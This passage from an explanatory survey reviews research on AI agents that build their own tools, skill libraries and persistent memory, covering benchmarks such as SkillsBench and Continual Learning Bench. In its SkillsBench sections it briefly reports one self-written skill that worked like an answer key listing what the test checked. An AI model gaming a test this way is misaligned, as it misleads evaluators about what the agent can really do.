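By 2026, models could write much more ambitious programs. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write programs for job-shop scheduling, the problem of ordering many jobs on many machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. For one problem with 100,000 operations, the best previously known schedule was 2.1% longer than a proven lower limit, and an agent-written program found a schedule only 0.6% longer than that limit.

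The same program, unchanged, improved the best known schedules for all ten problems in that family. Given equal time on the same computer, it came within 0.0–1.8% of the lower limits, compared with 2.6–5.8% for CP Optimizer and 2.4–4.4% for Hexaly, both commercial programs. CP Optimizer was still better on one set of problems that included transport robots. The researchers gave the agent goals, feedback and papers in some sessions but wrote none of the scheduling code.

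Scheduling suits this approach because a schedule is easy to check even when a good one is hard to find. The agent can therefore tell whether each change to its program helps. Games also give clear results, and one of the frozen models in Singh and colleagues' experiments wrote its own chess engine.

### Building tools in the middle of a task

In most of these studies, making a tool was the task itself or a separate stage before it. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an agent build tools while it fixed a bug in a software project. They started from mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that lets a model type commands into a shell, the standard text interface to a computer. They changed only the prompts. In the opening instructions, they explained how to save a tool as a script and said that it didn't have to be general. They also added a message after every command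 that prompted the model to consider whether a new tool would help.

Many of the tools were simple. One edited files and gave a warning if it couldn't find the text to replace, which the usual shell command doesn't do. Another searched the code but showed only the first 20 matches, which saved space in the context window. For a library-catalogue project, the agent wrote a program to display the catalogue's specialised record files in readable form.

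The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

| Model | Solved with shell only | Solved with self-made tools | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 → $0.48 |

The agent started each problem without the tools it had built for earlier ones, so these gains of three to five points arose within single tasks. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 45.8% of problems by building its own tools this way, compared with 43.6% when it used a scaffold of nearly 7,000 lines that included tools made by people.

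The tools themselves may not have caused the whole gain. On a random sample of 50 problems, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 62% with the shell alone and 64% when only the opening instructions mentioned tools. It solved 76% when a question about tools also followed every command, although it made only slightly more tools (3.3 per problem instead of 2.9). The repeated question may have helped partly by making the model review its progress. A message that asked for a review without mentioning tools could have tested this. The sample is also small, so the 12-point difference is only six problems. On the same sample, the weakest model, GPT-5-Nano, fell from 44% to 14% because it misunderstood the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop.

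Newer models may benefit less from writing their own tools. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 654 office tasks, some set in a simulated software company and the rest covering banking, consulting and law. One condition gave the models a shell and a folder that lasted from task to task, and encouraged them to fill the folder with reusable tools. Another gave them only the shell. On the software company tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 67.1% with the folder and 69.4% without it, while GPT-5.5 scored 66.4% with it and 67.1% without. On the banking, consulting and law tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 46.9% with the folder and 48.5% without it, while GPT-5.5 scored 45.9% with it and 44.6% without. None of these differences is large enough to distinguish from chance.

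One likely reason is that developers now train models to work in a shell, and a model that can write a short program inside a single command has less need to save one. The tasks may also have varied too much for the same tool to be useful often. Reuse didn't make GPT-5.5 more reliable either. On the second collection, 80% of its calls to saved tools succeeded, compared with 86% of its newly written commands.

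### Tools tested before the agent needs them

Repetition is much more common in industry. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles alarms on the loading docks of Amazon warehouses. The agent follows a written procedure with 44 decision points, such as whether a machine's error rate is above a limit. Its original version wrote new code at every decision point it reached, for every alarm, even though the procedure and databases stayed the same.

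Before any alarm arrives, the new system makes one tool for each decision point. First, an agent works through three sample cases on the real databases and records its code, the data it found and whether its answers were right. A second model uses this record and the written procedure to write a tool, which the system runs on 100 to 200 cases with known answers. If any answers are wrong, a model diagnoses the failures and the second model rewrites the tool, up to three times. The system keeps the best version. If a tool crashes during a real alarm, the agent goes back to writing its own code for that step.

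A tool counted as correct only if it gave the right answer on every case in a separate test set. The model GLM-4.7 made a correct tool 75.7% of the time when it had only the written procedure. Adding the record of sample cases alone raised this to 84.9%, adding testing and repair alone raised it to 89.3%, and adding both raised it to 94.5%. The procedure left out details such as the names of data fields and how to treat missing values, which the model could learn only by looking at the data.

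In use, the tools cut the median time to handle an alarm by 42%. On 1,500 past alarms, the error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.8% with one small model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. The researchers had trained each model separately for work with and without tools, so the weights also differed in these comparisons. In another test, they kept the weights fixed, using the first model after its training with tools. It was right on 98.2% of alarms with the tools and 96.9% without them.

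Generating all 44 tools took about 800,000 tokens, and they reduced the agent's output from 14,998 to 6,225 tokens per alarm. At a saving of 8,773 tokens per alarm, the tools had saved more tokens than they took to generate by the 92nd alarm, and the agent has used them on more than 5,000. This estimate is rough because a larger model wrote the tools, and its tokens cost more. It also leaves out the work of the experts who specified the correct answers.

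An agent working alone on an unfamiliar job would rarely have hundreds of cases with known answers. Kujanpää and colleagues also tried a version without known answers. The system wrote ten candidate tools for each decision point, treated the majority answer on each sample case as correct, and used other models to check the reasoning and code. It made a correct tool 91.6% of the time. This is encouraging for agents that have to test their own tools, though this version relied on stronger models as judges.

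### Faulty tools and unnecessary ones

An agent's first draft of a tool is often wrong. Of the 20 attempts that Ming and colleagues recorded, only three produced a program that worked without repair. An untested tool can therefore make an agent less reliable, especially if the tool returns a plausible wrong answer instead of crashing.

Repair can also make a tool worse. One of Amazon's warehouse tools had to average readings over five minutes. The first version was correct except for a small mistake at the edge of the time window, which made it fail six test cases. Two rounds later, the model had switched to a ten-minute average, which failed fewer cases but no longer followed the procedure. Adding more test cases and clarifying the procedure for the few remaining problem tools raised the overall success rate to 99.9%.

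A correct tool can start giving wrong results when its environment changes. One of the warehouse databases switched without notice from percentages to decimals, so that 75 became 0.75. The change did not make the tools crash, and the fallback would not have helped. A monitoring agent found the problem because it logged every tool's results and noticed that the values had shifted.

Other tools work but are too specific to use again. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined two systems that collect tools while solving mathematical problems, and found that neither directly reused what it had collected. Researchers had taken the systems' reported score gains as a sign that the collections were useful. According to *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), the results stored by one of the systems, the theorem prover LEGO-Prover, were too narrow to help with other problems.

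Reuse is still limited in newer agents. In tests of general computer work, *CUAWright* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol created 776 program files and ran only 192 of them (25%) more than once. A script can be useful even if it runs only once, since a single run that processes 10,000 rows replaces 10,000 small operations. But saving a script that is never run again brings no further benefit, and a large collection can make an agent less efficient. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) compared three web agents with and without their tools and found that tools generally increased token use. The agent with the largest collection also took more steps, which the study attributes to searching for tools and inspecting them.

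Models are also poor at deciding when a tool is worth making. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) gave models a series of 60 mathematical problems of eight types and let them write only three scripts. Three of the types came up often and five rarely, but the models didn't know which. The best strategy is to wait until a type comes up again before writing a script for it. When the same choice was presented as a game about collecting coloured balls, the models mostly waited. Claude Opus 4.8 chose a colour on its first appearance in only 4% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 24%. When they had to write real scripts, they wrote one on a type's first appearance in 99% and 100% of cases. In their reasoning, the models hardly mentioned whether a problem might recur until they had almost no scripts left. An agent without a fixed limit on scripts would lose less from this habit, because an unnecessary tool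 would waste tokens and time but wouldn't prevent it from making a useful one later.

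## Do skills that agents write for themselves help on later tasks?

A script that compares two tables does only one operation. If the billing agent's next job is to move a payroll system, a skill that covers the whole job may be more useful: which records to inspect first, how to rehearse the import, and what tends to go wrong. A searchable collection of an agent's skills is called a skill library.

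Voyager, a Minecraft agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues presented in 2023, made the idea of agents writing their own skills well known. It ran on GPT-4 without retraining. GPT-4 set the curriculum, using the agent's inventory and past achievements to propose a slightly harder task, such as making a stone pickaxe after a wooden one. It then wrote a program for the task and corrected it using error messages and the state of the game. A separate call to GPT-4 checked whether the task was complete. If it was, Voyager saved the program under a description of what it did, and later programs could call it.

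Voyager collected 3.3 times as many different items as the best earlier agent and reached key stages of Minecraft up to 15.3 times faster. Without its skill library, its progress levelled off in the later stages. Removing only the self-verification step cut the number of items by 73%. However, Minecraft suits a library unusually well because its rules stay the same and advanced items require simpler ones, so the agent repeatedly needs its old programs.

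### What a skill holds and how an agent finds it

Voyager's skills were programs, but most current skills are mainly text. In the format Anthropic published in October 2025, a skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a short description, followed by instructions. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million public skills. Among those they could download, the median instruction file was about 1,200 tokens long, and 60% of the skills contained only an instruction file.

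An agent at first sees only each skill's name and description, and loads the full instructions when it judges the skill relevant. This saves space in the context window, but a good skill with a poor description may go unused. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for planning household actions whose instructions were correct, but agents failed every run because they never loaded it. Rewriting only the description raised the success rate to 100%.

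According to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a skill must be something the agent can call, with results it can verify, and it must combine with other skills into longer routines. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Memento-Skills*, describe a full cycle of checking and revision. After a wrong answer:

1. A model reads the record of the attempt and identifies the skill most responsible for the failure.
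2. It edits that skill. If the skill has failed too often, it writes a new one or restructures the old one.
3. The system invents a test case and runs the edited skill on it. If the skill fails, the system restores the previous version.
4. The agent tries the question again.

### Skills written before the first attempt

SkillsBench runs each task with and without skills to test whether they help. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science, and automatic tests determine whether each run passes. Li and colleagues evaluated 18 combinations of model and scaffold, and ran each task three times per condition. People wrote the skills independently of the benchmark, and the rules forbade skills that contained the answer to a particular task. The task instructions didn't mention the skills, so the agent had to discover them.

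These human-curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every configuration improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, where training probably covered more of the procedures. Skills can also make up for a weaker model. MiniMax M2.7 had a pass rate of 34.9% with skills, slightly higher than the stronger GLM 5.1 had without them (32.7%).

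Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills on three configurations. One session received the task, Anthropic's guide to writing skills, and instructions not to solve the task. A new session then attempted the task with only the skills from the first session.

| Scaffold and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
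| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points. To find out why, the researchers read the records of a few runs in which the conditions gave very different results. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. In Claude Code, where both sessions shared a workspace, the agent could spend the whole run writing skills. On one task, it made a correct 3D file in the first session but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The run ended before the agent had finished writing the skill.

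When agents did use the skills, they sometimes followed mistakes in them without question. One skill for calculating the mass of a scanned object stated that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script that converted them. Both runs that used it gave a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written skill included a warning against that assumption. The maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the example is less clear-cut. The most successful self-written skill listed the elements of a web page that the test would check, so it was closer to an answer key than a reusable procedure.

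These reasons don't fully explain the loss, because a skill that an agent never opens shouldn't make it perform much worse than it would with no skill. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, found an average loss of only 1.3 points. Figures from that version quoted by Zhang and colleagues show a small gain for Claude Opus 4.6, from 29.9% to 32.0%. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Luna scored 42.9% with self-written skills and 45.5% without. Skills written before any attempt at a task therefore seem to bring little or no benefit, but a loss of around ten points may be specific to one experimental set-up.

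### Skills written after an attempt

The results are much better when agents try a similar task first. Zhang and colleagues paired each of 83 SkillsBench tasks with a training version that had the same structure but different data. Four agents tried different approaches to the training version. Another agent compared the successes with the failures and wrote a skill. A separate session then checked the skill for details that applied only to the training data. In a second round, new agents used the skill, and the writer corrected it where it had misled them.

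With Claude Opus 4.6, the pass rate on the original tasks was 29.9% without skills and 43.6% with human-curated ones. It rose to 48.2% with skills from the first round and 56.9% with skills from both rounds. About two-thirds of the 27-point gain came from the first round, when the skill was written after an attempt, before any revision.

Skill∞ starts from a skill with no useful content and revises it up to four times. An optimising agent, which runs on the same model as the agent doing the tasks, reads the record of a training attempt, diagnoses what went wrong and proposes revisions. An independent reviewer rejects revisions that make no substantial change or that agents never load. On a task that involved exporting parts of a 3D scene, the agent failed all five test runs with the first version of the skill. The optimising agent found that the exported parts were in the wrong positions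 and added a script to place them correctly. With the revised skill, the agent passed all five runs.

The revision procedure is itself a skill, which the agent also improved by practising on other skill-writing tasks. Under one new rule, when a revision scored no better than the previous version, the agent could select it only if the record showed progress on the failure it was meant to fix.

On the 83 original tasks, GPT-6 Luna passed 60.7% with the final skills, 56.4% with human-curated skills and 45.5% without skills. Without the improvements to the revision procedure, it passed 55.9%. The final skills also outperformed the human-curated ones with GPT-5.6 Luna (66.5% against 61.2%) and with a different scaffold (56.9% against 53.3%).

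The revised skills led the human-curated ones by 4.3 points overall, but results varied widely between fields. In mathematics, the revised skills scored 92.0% and the human-curated ones 40.0%, but there were only five mathematics tasks. On the other 78 tasks, the lead was about 1.3 points. Human-curated skills were well ahead in cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%), natural science (67.1% against 57.1%) and finance (37.8% against 26.7%).

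The comparison was also uneven, because the optimising agent could read the training tasks' tests and reference solutions. It could tailor its skills to that type of task, whereas the human-curated skills were more general. Tao and colleagues have therefore shown that agents can write very good skills for a known type of task with reliable tests, but not that agents are generally better than people at writing skills.

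### Feedback, repetition or similar tasks?

Skills developed on similar tasks helped less when the feedback came from model graders than when it came from the actual test results. Zhang and colleagues gave the same training tasks to an agent following a version of Anthropic's skill-writing guide adapted to work without a person. The agent also ran and revised its drafts, but model graders judged the results. With its skills, the score was 33.9%, only four points higher than without any skills.

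The two methods differ in more than their feedback, however. The better method also tried four deliberately different approaches, and it wrote no skills for 20 tasks that the agent could already do. On those tasks, the adapted guide's skills cut the success rate from 94% to 45%. But the better method also led on 11 tasks that the agent had never passed without skills and often passed with human-curated ones. It scored 70% on these after one round, compared with 11% for the adapted guide.

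*FreeEvolve* (2026) tested feedback more directly by comparing two rewrites of a skill for improving other skills, one informed by the results of running it and one made by a model that hadn't seen any results. The informed rewrite did better in every environment and beat the original skill by 6.9 points on average.

Agents can sometimes supply their own feedback. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoLib, a Microsoft system that collects skills and written lessons without access to correct answers. For programming problems, the model writes its own tests and measures how many a solution passes. For reasoning problems, it takes a majority vote among several answers, and for longer tasks it judges how many sub-goals it has reached. With equal computation, EvoLib outperformed earlier methods of storing lessons and methods that made extra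 attempts at each problem. It kept its advantage when the researchers used a weaker model as the judge. However, the model may return to the same problem several times, so the results don't show how much the library would help with a single attempt at a new problem.

Self-written skills also help more when later tasks resemble earlier ones. *Memento-Skills* compares a system that revises its skills with one that can retrieve skills and collect feedback but not revise them, using separate questions for training and testing. On GAIA, a varied set of practical research questions, revision raised accuracy from 52.3% to 66.0%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, it raised accuracy from 17.9% to 38.7%. The researchers attribute the larger gain to the exam's subject categories, because a skill refined on one biology question often helped with another. Most of the skills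 refined on GAIA's training questions were never used on its test questions.

That makes the GAIA gain hard to interpret. The test had only 65 questions, so the 13.7-point difference is about nine questions, and unused skills can't have caused it. Some of the gain may have come from a few widely useful skills and some from chance.

A skill can also fail on a task that only looks similar to the one it was learned on. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to fill in forms by practising on a medical questionnaire. Its skill included a rule to leave a field blank if the instructions didn't mention it. The agent was then tested on a court form, where such fields needed a "no". It had passed all four runs on the medical form without the skill, but it failed all five on the court form with the skill. Revising the skill made the problem worse, because the agent practised on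 the medical form again and strengthened the rule.

The three explanations overlap. A similar task gives the agent something worth learning, feedback shows which parts of its procedure failed, and another round helps if it exposes a new problem. None of these experiments varied all three separately. This suggests that the billing agent should migrate one branch's records and check the totals before it writes a guide for the other branches.

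### What an audit of SkillsBench changed

In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (November 2026), Zhang and Long examined the code behind SkillsBench and reanalysed 7,554 public runs. Their totals differ from the benchmark paper's because their data came from an earlier snapshot with a slightly different set of configurations.

The skills for three tasks contained rules that the tests enforced but the task instructions left out. In one task, the agent had to calculate the distance from an earthquake to the edge of a tectonic plate to within 0.01 km. The answer depended on how the agent represented the curved Earth. A standard great-circle calculation gave 3,553 km and failed, while the map projection named in the skill gave 3,878 km and passed. In another task, a spreadsheet with correct formulas failed the test unless the file also contained their calculated values, and the skill included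 an instruction to save them.

Skills produced an average gain of 74.6 points on these three tasks. The three tasks accounted for 18% of the total improvement, and removing them reduced the average gain from 18.7 to 16.1 points. Part of the gain on these tasks could still be real help, since saving calculated values is good advice for anyone using spreadsheets. An agent writing a skill before its first attempt could not learn these hidden rules, but Skill∞ could find similar rules in the training tests. This could widen the gap between skills written before an attempt and the other kinds.

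Four tasks also had placeholder folders next to their real skills, some containing files with only notes such as "TODO". Zhang and Long found no evidence that the placeholders did harm, probably because agents rarely need to open them.

The audit casts more doubt on claims that human-curated skills make particular tasks worse. With at most three runs per condition, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time will pass all three runs without skills in about a third of cases ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$). Any failure in the runs with skills then looks like harm caused by the skills. This is regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. When Zhang and Long selected cases with a success rate of at least 80% without skills, adding skills appeared to lower that rate by 16.1 points. In runs they had not used for the selection, the drop was 0.5 points.

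After correction for the number of tests, 26 of 83 tasks showed a significant gain and none showed a significant loss. This supports the main finding that good human-written skills help. The skills may still have hurt performance on some tasks, since the analysis had so few runs per task that it could reliably detect only losses of more than about 24 points. The audit didn't examine self-written skills. Regression to the mean can't easily explain their poor results, because those are averages over the whole benchmark rather than over tasks selected for an unusually high score.

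### When the library grows

A larger library covers more tasks but gives the agent more wrong skills to choose from. In SkillsBench, scores rose by 18 or 19 points on tasks supplied with one to three skills, but by only 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. Long skills also helped little, with the most exhaustive instruction files adding only 0.7 points, though just five tasks had them. Tasks with many or long skills may differ in other ways, so these figures are suggestive at best.

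*EVOHARNESSBENCH* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a growing scaffold more directly, by adding tools, skills or specialist agents while keeping the agents' earlier tasks unchanged. Everything a task required remained available. Adding tools still reduced performance on the earlier tasks by 12.1%, adding skills by 13.8%, and adding specialist agents by 46.4%. The model's weights stayed fixed, so the losses came from having to find and use the right items in a larger collection.

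Agents that learned as the skill library grew still performed 3.3% worse with it than with only the skills relevant to each task. Ke and colleagues supplied these libraries rather than having the agents write them. A self-written library could be harder to use if it fills with near-duplicates, or easier if the agent describes its skills in the terms it later searches for.

Better search for stored skills helps up to a point. *Memento-Skills* compared three search methods on 140 artificial requests. Keyword search ranked the right skill first for 32% of requests, while a model that compares the meanings of texts did so for 54%. Training that model further on which skills suit which requests raised this to 60%. In complete tasks, the success rates with these three methods were 50%, 79% and 80%, so the extra training barely helped. Agents succeeded more often than the search ranked the right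 skill first, which suggests that they can often manage without the best match.

EvoLib limits growth by merging similar entries and giving more weight to those that prove useful. After several attempts at a problem, it measures the value of an entry $z$ as

$$\ln(\text{average score with } z) - \ln(\text{average score without } z).$$

Microsoft's *EvoLib* gives each entry a value by comparing average scores with and without the entry in the context. If attempts average 0.8 with it and 0.4 without it, the value is $\ln(0.8/0.4) \approx 0.69$. EvoLib averages this value over later problems, and for skills it adds a measure of how well the solutions that contained them scored. When a more general skill makes an older one unnecessary, the older skill's value falls and EvoLib selects it less often but doesn't delete it. *EvoLib* reports that performance stayed stable when the researchers mixed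 different kinds of tasks in different orders.

Merging carries the same risk as summarising a long history again and again. Xu and colleagues point out that a model that repeatedly rewrites stored lessons can remove the conditions under which they apply.

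## When does persistent memory improve an agent, and when does it harm it?

A skill describes how to do a type of job. Much of what the billing agent learns is more specific, such as which branch office writes its dates the other way round, which tables it has already moved, and why it gave up on the first import. If it keeps these facts in persistent memory, it doesn't have to rediscover them the next day. But it may trust a note that was wrong from the start or is now out of date.

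### Operations and forms

A memory system has five operations. Suppose the billing agent discovers that the Leeds branch puts the month first.

1. **Write.** The agent saves a note about the Leeds dates.
2. **Index.** The system stores the note in a way that makes it possible to find, for example under a file name, with keywords, or with a numerical representation of its meaning.
3. **Retrieve.** Before it imports the Leeds records, the agent opens or searches for the note, which then enters its context window.
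4. **Revise.** The agent finds that Leeds changed its date format in 2015, and adds this to the note.
5. **Delete.** When all the Leeds records have moved, the agent removes the note.

Revision and deletion usually depend on retrieval, because the system has to find the old note before it can change it.

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) distinguishes four forms of memory. The table is based on 박's Korean summary of the article, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026).

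| Form | What it holds | How the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | The original requests, actions and observations | Searches or rereads them to check what happened |
| Curated notes | Observations, rules and plans that the agent judged important | Opens the relevant files |
| Linked pages (a "wiki") | Knowledge from many records, organised by subject | Follows links from one page to another |
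| Text loaded at the start of every session | A few short facts and pointers | Has it in context without searching |

Raw logs preserve the most detail but are slow to read. Text loaded at the start is the easiest to use, but it takes up space in every session, and any mistake in it is loaded again each time. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, therefore loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of its main memory file. The agent reads other notes when it needs them. Anthropic's *Memory tool* explains that loading everything could overwhelm the context window. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, every change to a note in the company's hosted agents creates a permanent version, so a developer can recover what the agent overwrote.

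### Early memory systems

Three systems from 2023 introduced many of these ideas. Reflexion had a model write a lesson after a failed attempt and read it before the next one. Generative Agents, a simulation of people in a small town, ranked each character's memories by how recent, important and relevant they were. MemGPT treated the context window like a computer's working memory and external storage like its disk. *Research Papers & Technical White Papers on Agent Memory* describes how the model itself moved text between the two.

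Later systems were designed to build up general lessons over many tasks. In 2025, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues presented Dynamic Cheatsheet, which lets a model keep a document of strategies and code as it answers a series of questions. GPT-4o's success rate on the Game of 24 rose from about 10% to 99% after it saved and reused a Python program. That gain came mostly from the tool, since the memory only had to preserve one good program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on AIME problems more than doubled.

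Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), also from 2025, addresses the risk that a model will lose useful information when it repeatedly rewrites all its notes. In one test, a model cut its notes from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single rewrite. Its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored without any notes. ACE instead adds and edits separate entries in a "playbook". Its developers reported that it outperformed strong alternatives by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial tasks.

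ReasoningBank, from Siru Ouyang and colleagues in the same year, has a model judge its own attempts and extract lessons from both successes and failures. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, agents using it had success rates 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points higher than the same agents without memory, depending on the model. In all three cases, the system's developers ran the tests.

### Subtracting what the agent could already do

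A strong model may score well without memory, so *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) ran each system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. The gain from memory is the difference in reward between the two runs.

The benchmark covers six domains: fixing bugs in software projects, mapping radio channels, estimating patients' survival from a series of clinical studies, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting furniture sales. Each domain has a sequence of 12 to 120 problems that share a hidden structure general training could not have taught, such as an opponent's betting habits.

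In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews and may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. The column names are obscure, and one product group stores its prices in cents while the others use dollars. A correct answer scores one minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores zero. After question 20, a migration changes some of the tables, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

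To compare domains, the researchers divide the gain by the largest gain that the system could have made:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{memory}} - \bar{r}_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{fresh}}}.$$

Here $\bar{r}_{\text{memory}}$ and $\bar{r}_{\text{fresh}}$ are the average rewards with and without experience, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average. Suppose an agent always answers correctly but needs 12 queries per question without experience and 6 with it. Its average rewards are 0.2 and 0.6, so it has gained 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, and $\hat{g} = 0.5$. A stronger agent that goes from 6 queries to 3 improves its reward from 0.6 to 0.8. It gains 0.2 out of a possible 0.4, so its $\hat{g}$ is also 0.5.

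The simplest system in the comparison kept the full history of earlier problems in the context window. "Notepad" had the model maintain its own notes, and Mem0 automatically extracted memories and retrieved the ten most relevant at each step. Claude Code and Codex kept one long conversation and compacted it when it grew too long. The table gives averages over the six domains. The reward scale runs from zero, set at GPT-5.4's score without memory, to the maximum score.

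| Model | Memory | Reward | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 6.6% | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.8 |
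| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Plain in-context learning from the full history earned the highest reward with both models. ACE cost more than three times as much and had less than half the gain. In-context learning's advantage over Mem0 is less clear because their gains were almost the same. Mem0's gain is higher (22.4% against 18.9%) on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, whose averages differ slightly from the paper's.

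The averages also hide large differences between tasks. At poker, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the betting unit) over 120 hands when it treated each hand separately. It won 340 with the full history and only 115 with its own notes. In sales forecasting, notes worked slightly better than the full history. In software projects, Mem0 had the largest gain of any system.

Gain can be misleading by itself. On the survival estimates, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of all twelve systems tested but still had the lowest reward because it started so badly.

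The one advantage of notes appeared when the conditions of a task changed, such as when a new poker opponent arrived. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad then benefited more from earlier experience than any other system. GPT-5.4 with the full history learned almost entirely from repeated exposure to the same conditions. After a change, a note such as "this type of opponent never folds" may be easier to use than a record of dozens of past hands.

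The benchmark also favours the full history because its sequences are fairly short. On a task lasting weeks, the agent would have to select from that history or summarise it.

### What newer models write down

Models have become better at keeping notes. Anthropic ran the benchmark's database task on several generations of Claude. Each question came in a new session, and only a folder of notes carried over. After each question, the agent learned the correct answer and could write a note. The details come from a Chinese news account, 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026).

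Claude Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses about what had gone wrong. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 marked answers as confirmed and added corrections after mistakes. Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole cycle of recording a failure, proposing an explanation, testing it and saving the result as a rule, along with how it had verified the rule.

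For the most recent models, 박 reports that memory raised the average reward from 0.655 to 0.838 for Opus 5.5, from 0.644 to 0.833 for Sonnet 5.5, and from 0.564 to about 0.82 for Opus 5. $\hat{g}$ was 53% for the first two and about 60% for Opus 5. The newer models therefore didn't gain more from memory than Opus 5 did, partly because they were already better without it. Even without memory, Opus 5.5 scored higher than the best system in the original benchmark did with memory (0.551), though the scaffolds differed.

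Anthropic also compared how two models kept notes while playing Pokémon Red, an adventure game in which the player collects badges. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and earned one badge. It made a file for every battle, item and character. The game kept changing, so these records soon went out of date, and the model spent more and more time on them. At one point, it created six files and deleted nine over 17 steps without moving in the game.

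The much newer Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus one file with its current goals and rules for using its memory. It had earned four badges. It saved mainly plans, routes and strategies, and left out facts that the screen already showed, such as how much money the player had. Opus 5.5 took a similar approach and finished the game.

The comparison shows how note-taking has changed but not how much the better notes contributed, because Fable 5 is also much better at reading the screen, planning and most other things. Anthropic could have isolated the effect of the notes by having one model continue the game from each folder.

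Some of Fable 5's rules may also be mistaken. After failing to catch an easy Pokémon seven times in a row, it changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded at once. It then saved a rule to change the timing after three failures. Catching a Pokémon depends partly on chance, so one success is weak evidence for the rule.

### How much instruction helps

Older models often failed to use the memory they had. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time. When Anthropic told it to read them first and to test its explanations for wrong answers, its score on the database task almost doubled. Sonnet 5 read its notes first nine times out of ten without being told.

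Detailed rules for using memory could harm stronger models. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 improved considerably when told only that a memory folder was available, but both lost most of that benefit when told to record only failures. This makes sense in the database task, because a correct query shows what the columns mean and is at least as useful as a list of mistakes.

Without instructions, Sonnet 4.6 scored low both because it took poor notes and because it used the memory poorly. Adding one sentence to the prompt changed the result. An evaluator who gives a model a memory folder and sees no improvement should therefore check whether the model opened the folder.

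### Correcting notes between sessions

An agent may still misunderstand the situation when it writes a note. Consolidation lets it correct or reorganise its memory later, in an offline pass where it reviews past records. Anthropic calls this "dreaming" and added it to its hosted agents in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). The idea draws on work on "sleep-time compute" by the company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, in which a model reorganises its context between requests.

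The clearest example comes from Pokémon Red. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. The player can jump down a ledge near the entrance but can't climb back up. Claude used the nearby Pokémon Center as a landmark, but wrongly noted that the building was on the eastern side. When Claude left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed the mountain and wrote that down too.

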